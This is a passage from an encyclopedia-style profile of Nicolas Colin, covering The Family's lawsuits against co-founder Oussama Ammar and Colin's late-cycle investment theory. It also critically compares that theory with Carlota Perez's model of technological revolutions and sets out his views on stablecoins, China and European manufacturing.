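The pandemic cut off The Family's income from events and courses. It closed its Paris office in 2020, and half of its 24 employees left. Outside investors put money into its deals until 2021, but Sifted's *Lost millions, a luxury cottage under threat* (2024) reports that Colin and Zagury were by then only managing the existing portfolio. Colin said they could not resume investing while they were in litigation with Ammar, who left in November 2021. They accuse him of diverting millions of euros, including money investors had provided to buy shares in companies such as SpaceX, Airbnb and Stripe. Ammar denies it. He says that The Family was run informally, that many of the payments reimbursed expenses he had covered, and that his co-founders made him a scapegoat for the firm's financial problems. He also says the firm owes him money.

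In *The Family (Global Godfathers) SPC et al. v Oussama Ammar et al* (2023), the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands found that Ammar had misappropriated €3.42 million, and added €3.95 million for lost profits. He had taken no part in the case, so the judge relied on The Family's evidence, much of it from Colin, whom nobody cross-examined. The court rejected a late challenge from Ammar in August 2024, and he said he would appeal. An English court struck out his defence after he failed to comply with its orders, and in 2025 it held him liable for fraud and breach of fiduciary duty and ordered him to pay £6.48 million. He called that decision "non-adversarial", according to a Sifted article republished by BeBeez. Colin replied that Ammar had chosen not to take part and had missed the deadline to appeal. The Family still needed French courts to recognise the foreign judgments before it could seize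 his assets in France. In The Family's own French cases, one court found in June 2023 that there was too little evidence of misappropriation at that stage, and in October another ordered Ammar to repay €50,000, an order he appealed.

Ammar also faces criminal proceedings in France for breach of trust, forgery and money laundering. Some investors now blame Colin and Zagury as well, and Pichard and Henni (2026) report in *The Family* that several are seeking damages from the two and that a recent court decision has strengthened the investors' position. One investor has filed a criminal complaint against all three founders, which led to a preliminary inquiry in late 2025. He accuses Colin and Zagury of failing to check that the money had been invested and to stop Ammar. No investor suspects either of them of taking any of the money. In the English case, Colin and Zagury said that Ammar had deliberately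 bypassed the firm's financial controls and that they had known nothing about what he was doing.

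## Newsletters, advising and the argument that AI is late-cycle (2017–2026)

Colin started a newsletter in 2017, a year he later described as the peak of The Family's business. He told Hidden Forces that he was then "kind of like the foreign minister for the startup world". In the early issues, he argued that Europe should help startups grow instead of resisting them.

The newsletter, *European Straits*, was subtitled "The Entrepreneurial Age, viewed from Europe", according to the directory Reletter. The Entrepreneurial Age was Colin's name for an economy led by technology companies, after a "Fordist Age" led by manufacturers. In September 2021 he set out his investment thesis in an issue that is now in the archive of the newsletter's successor, *Drift Signal*. He wrote that investors had long thought Silicon Valley's way of building technology companies was the only one, but China had then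 shown that a very different way could work. He concluded that there were probably others, including a European one that nobody had yet discovered. He looked for it in Europe's dense cities, the feature of the continent that Americans seemed to admire most.

By then he had dropped the paid edition, and he wrote little between 2021 and 2023 while he restructured The Family. He returned to regular writing in 2025, with the newsletter renamed *Drift Signal*. During the break, ChatGPT had appeared, Russia had invaded Ukraine and American voters had re-elected Donald Trump. Colin said writing was his best way to catch up.

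His opinions had changed too. According to the biography on the web page for his Hidden Forces interview, *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, he was captivated in 2013 by the idea of software taking over the economy. By 2019 he was asking whether manufacturing still mattered, and in 2023 he declared that "the door is closing on startups".

In December 2025 Colin said he was managing The Family's portfolio of about a hundred companies, advising investment firms on research and markets, and writing several newsletters. According to the biography, which doesn't name the boards, he also sits on several. No change in these roles was known by early December 2026. His main newsletter besides *Drift Signal* is *Currency of Power*, which he writes with Marieke Flament, a digital currency specialist who used to work for the stablecoin company Circle.

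### Perez's model

*Drift Signal* relies heavily on Carlota Perez, whose history of mass production Colin had already used in *Hedge*. He found her work through Bill Janeway, a venture capitalist who became his mentor, and Colin later got to know Perez.

In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez defined a technological revolution as a group of closely connected innovations that transforms the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap input, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure. She counts five: the Industrial Revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel, electricity and heavy engineering from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information technology from the 1970s. Colin calls the fifth the age of computing and networks.

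Each revolution goes through similar phases.

| Phase | What happens | In the age of mass production |
|---|---|---|
| Irruption | Investors fund new technologies | From the 1910s |
| Frenzy | Speculation takes over and inequality grows | 1920s |
| Turning point | After a crash, governments build new institutions | 1930s and the war |
| Synergy | Growth spreads and the leading firms emerge | Post-war boom |
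| Maturity | Markets fill up and productivity gains run out | Late 1960s and 1970s |

In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), Perez explains that at the end of the cycle, the leading industries run out of new customers and of ways to raise productivity at about the same time. Their profits suffer, and investors start looking seriously for something new.

### Late-cycle investment theory

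In summer 2025 Colin published a 37-page essay, *Late-Cycle Investment Theory*, arguing that computing and networks had reached maturity. A second essay applied the theory to AI. Just Two Things' *AI might be the end of the digital wave* (2025) quotes three of his signs of maturity.

Colin thought the fall in startup funding in 2022 might be permanent. He borrowed the reasoning from the investor Jerry Neumann. A startup can beat a large company when nobody knows whether an idea will work, because the large company hesitates. Once the good ideas are obvious, the company with the most money has the advantage.

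His second sign is how AI arrived. OpenAI had Microsoft's computing power when it launched ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Amazon responded with billions of dollars. Colin contrasted this with the start of a revolution, when investment is patchy because few people understand what they are looking at. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) put spending on data centres by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over 2025 and 2026. But Perez's model also predicts heavy spending with uncertain returns during a frenzy, so the figure doesn't show which phase this is.

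The third sign is saturation. Colin argued that digital technology had reached nearly every sector where it could plausibly work, and that the exceptions, such as health care, education, construction and government services, might mark its natural limits. This is hard to reconcile with the second essay, where he wrote that AI was carrying computing into "previously untouchable sectors". If AI can transform health care and construction, computing still has a very large market left to enter.

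On Hidden Forces he gave most weight to a fourth sign, the dominance of a few companies. Investors crowd into the "Magnificent Seven" American technology stocks much as they crowded into the "Nifty Fifty", the blue-chip shares of the late 1960s and early 1970s. He cited General Electric and IBM from the earlier group. IBM is an awkward example because it made computers, so it belonged at least partly to the revolution that was about to begin.

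Colin compares AI to lean production, the system Toyota developed to make cars with less waste. Western manufacturers adopted it from the 1970s, and it kept mass production going for decades without replacing it. Suppose an insurer that already has a database, a website and digital forms uses AI to read claims. The AI lets it handle letters and photographs that its older software could not interpret, with fewer staff, but the insurer still sells the same insurance through the same network. If most uses of AI are like this, the comparison is a good one.

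The theory favours investing in companies that already have the customers and organisation to use AI. Your Daily Eko's *Late Cycle Investment Theory*, a reader's summary, lists manufacturing, logistics and energy as sectors where Colin would invest, because digital technology there becomes part of a physical system that is hard to copy.

### Can a revolution be obvious?

Colin also saw the speed of AI's adoption as evidence that it was not a new revolution. He said on Hidden Forces that people must have understood it immediately, and "if everyone understands it in an instant, it's not radical". He added that the other large technology companies had similar models within about three months of ChatGPT's launch.

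The logic works only if radical technologies are always obscure at first. *Just Two Things* summarises his historical evidence that people recognised the importance of the spinning jenny, James Watt's steam engine, Ford's production line and the microprocessor only afterwards. But the railway age, which is on Perez's own list, is a counterexample because it began in public. In 1829 thousands of people watched George and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* win a locomotive contest at Rainhill, near Liverpool, and they could plainly see what it did. Perez even includes "highly visible" in her definition of a technological revolution.

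People can also understand what a product does without knowing what effects it will have. Anyone who typed a question into ChatGPT in 2022 could see that it wrote fluent answers, but they could infer little from that about which jobs it would change or which companies would profit.

A better explanation for the speed is that hundreds of millions of people already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, so a new service could reach them without anyone laying a cable. This supports Colin's conclusion that AI builds on the existing revolution, but it makes his argument about understanding unnecessary. Fast imitation mainly shows that rival companies already had the researchers and computers they needed.

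### Which phase is this?

Demetri Kofinas, who hosts Hidden Forces, asked Colin why the present was not an earlier phase, since growing inequality and political unrest come well before maturity in the model. Colin replied that the dominant companies had already emerged, which happens during synergy, and that in maturity they enjoy the resulting profits and political influence. He pointed to the technology industry's unusually close relationship with the Trump administration. He didn't explain why the unrest was appearing so late.

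Perez's own writing supports Kofinas. She considers both populism and "new giant monopolies or oligopolies", Colin's main evidence for maturity, typical of the midway turning point. She thinks information technology is still in the middle of its spread, and that its golden age lies ahead if governments regulate finance and steer investment towards green and widely shared growth. A June 2022 title in *Articles and Blogs* on her website is a question about why the "installation period", the first half of the cycle, has lasted so long.

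She does agree with Colin that AI is not a sixth revolution, and told Wladawsky-Berger (2025) so. But she compares it to plastics, a revolutionary technology within a larger revolution, which arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics went into almost every industry, changed how factories worked and ruined some countries that exported natural materials. Lean production came some forty years later, when mass production already had little room left to grow.

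If Perez is right, governments still have the chance to turn information technology into a long period of shared prosperity. Colin instead expects 20 or 30 years of growth driven mainly by trade and finance while the next revolution takes shape. In the previous cycle, the post-war welfare state came before the long boom and helped to spread its benefits. Colin places the equivalent boom in the 2010s, yet he says that the social contract for the digital economy still has to be written. Either that boom came without the institutions he considers essential, or it has not come yet, as Perez believes.

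### The theory in late 2026

Recent productivity figures fit Colin's theory better than they fit talk of an economic revolution. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years. But this is weak evidence for his late-cycle theory, because a real revolution can also take decades to affect the statistics while companies reorganise around it. Colin also expects AI to raise productivity, as lean production did, so a long run of ordinary figures would eventually count against him too.

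Competition between AI companies is a bigger problem for Colin's argument. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and neither is one of the Magnificent Seven. If the winners had been settled by the early 2020s, two newcomers should not be ahead of Google and Meta in the industry's most important technology. Colin can answer that both needed the older companies' money and data centres. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. So the older companies may collect much of the profit even if they do not make the best models, but that is a narrower claim than saying it is too late for startups.

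AI's results in mathematics also strain the comparison with lean production. Toyota's methods helped factories do familiar work better, but did not solve problems that had defeated the best people in a field for generations. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shape of spaces, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean.

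Perez's categories can accommodate these results, since they describe how an economy is organised, not how intelligent a machine can be. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself give industry a cheap new input or a new infrastructure. Her comparison of AI with plastics holds up better than Colin's with lean production, because plastics let people make things that nobody could make before. If AI does for drugs and materials what it has done for mathematics, even her version may need revising. She has allowed that AI combined with biotechnology and new materials could form the next revolution.

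### The 1970s and the future of money

Colin also uses the 1970s to predict what will happen to finance. He believes a technological revolution transforms the financial system last, because companies have to use the one they inherited until something breaks it. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. New York abolished fixed commissions for stockbrokers in 1975, entrepreneurs such as Michael Bloomberg built new tools for traders, and London deregulated its markets in the "Big Bang" of 1986.

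He sees a "Trump shock" in 2025 as the start of a similar sequence, which he expects to take about 15 years. The shock consisted of the April tariffs, the president's pressure on the Federal Reserve, and the GENIUS Act, which promoted *stablecoins*. These are digital tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, because the issuer holds reserves such as US government debt. Colin thinks AI agents will soon make huge numbers of small payments to one another, and that banks will struggle to keep up because they constantly have to reconcile separate records.

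Kofinas asked why gold had become such an obstacle even though the 19th century had combined a gold standard with massive investment. Colin replied that gold had made economies rigid and contributed to the disasters between the wars, but he conceded that the link he drew between technology and the end of the gold system was "more of an intuition".

He and Flament took the comparison further in "Barrels to Bytes", an essay in *Currency of Power*. In 1974 Saudi Arabia agreed to price its oil in dollars and invest its surplus in US government debt, in return for arms and security guarantees, so every country that needed oil needed dollars. Colin and Flament suggest that computing power is taking oil's place, as Naughton (2025) explains in *Why stablecoins*. The chipmaker Nvidia corresponds to the Saudi oil company Aramco, OpenAI to a refiner such as Exxon, and stablecoins to the dollars paid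 for oil. Since about 95% of stablecoins are linked to the dollar, demand for computing would help finance the American government.

The weak point is the link between computing and stablecoins. A German company that rents $10 million of computing power can pay by bank transfer, which adds nothing to stablecoin reserves. If it buys stablecoins to pay, the issuer may put the $10 million into government debt. But if the supplier cashes them in the next day, the issuer has to pay the money out. Saudi Arabia kept its surplus invested for years, and stablecoins would have a comparable effect only if people went on holding them.

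Kofinas also doubted the original story, because the world already used dollars in 1974 and the Saudis had few other places to put their money. Colin answered that the important thing was to make every oil buyer need dollars, and noted that American officials now give a similar reason for promoting stablecoins. Naughton treats the comparison as an analogy that helps people think about the long term but doesn't prove anything.

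### China, Europe and manufacturing

Colin now believes that industrial strength depends on manufacturing, and that software matters most when it is part of a physical product or a factory. He credits China with building up "process knowledge", the practical skill in making things that people learn mainly by doing. In the introduction to an interview about Apple's suppliers in China, he wrote that software was becoming a commodity while the advantage came from hardware.

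Colin compares the United States with late-Victorian Britain, which found that it could earn more from its empire and from finance than from factories. Each decision to favour them was rational at the time, but Britain then lost its industrial lead to Germany and the United States in the age of steel. He thinks the United States is now making the same mistake by relying on its financial markets and on oil and gas.

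He suggests that the next revolution will be the programmable electricity grid, in which software balances power from many small sources, but he calls this a hunch. The idea came from a week in New York in May 2025, when Arthur Kroeber, a China analyst at the research firm Gavekal, told him that China had overtaken France in the share of its energy use that comes from electricity. He also read two articles that week, one on programmable grids and one on China as the first "electrostate". China could export programmable grids to sunny African countries with little infrastructure to replace.

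Colin's hunch about the grid fails two of the tests he applies to AI. He classes AI as a continuation because it is more computing and more networks, but so is a grid run by software. He also argues that an idea everyone understands cannot be radical, so a newspaper feature about the electrostate should have made him doubt that the electrostate was radical. A better argument for the grid would be that it made energy much cheaper, since a cheap new input is part of Perez's definition.

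According to his biography, Europe gave up manufacturing without capturing technology and is now "stranded between paradigms". Colin is less gloomy about France, which he says has never led a technological revolution but has been good at following. He would let Chinese companies invest in Europe and form joint ventures with European ones, so that Europeans could learn from China as Chinese manufacturers once learned from Apple. He argues that Europe can do this more easily than America because it does not see China as a rival of its own size. People who know China have told him that Europeans will never be as determined to learn as the Chinese were. He accepts that language, pride and a comfortable life are obstacles.

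There does not appear to be a freely available essay in which Colin sets out a position on the EU's AI Act.

Even if factories return to Europe, Colin does not expect them to bring many jobs. China is automating quickly because its workforce is shrinking, and he expects other countries to adopt the same robots. Most people would then work in what he calls proximity services, such as care, teaching, shops and restaurants, where customers want to deal with a human being. These workers have to live near their customers, often in cities where they cannot afford the rent. He therefore thinks housing will be as central to the next social contract as the factory floor was to the last.
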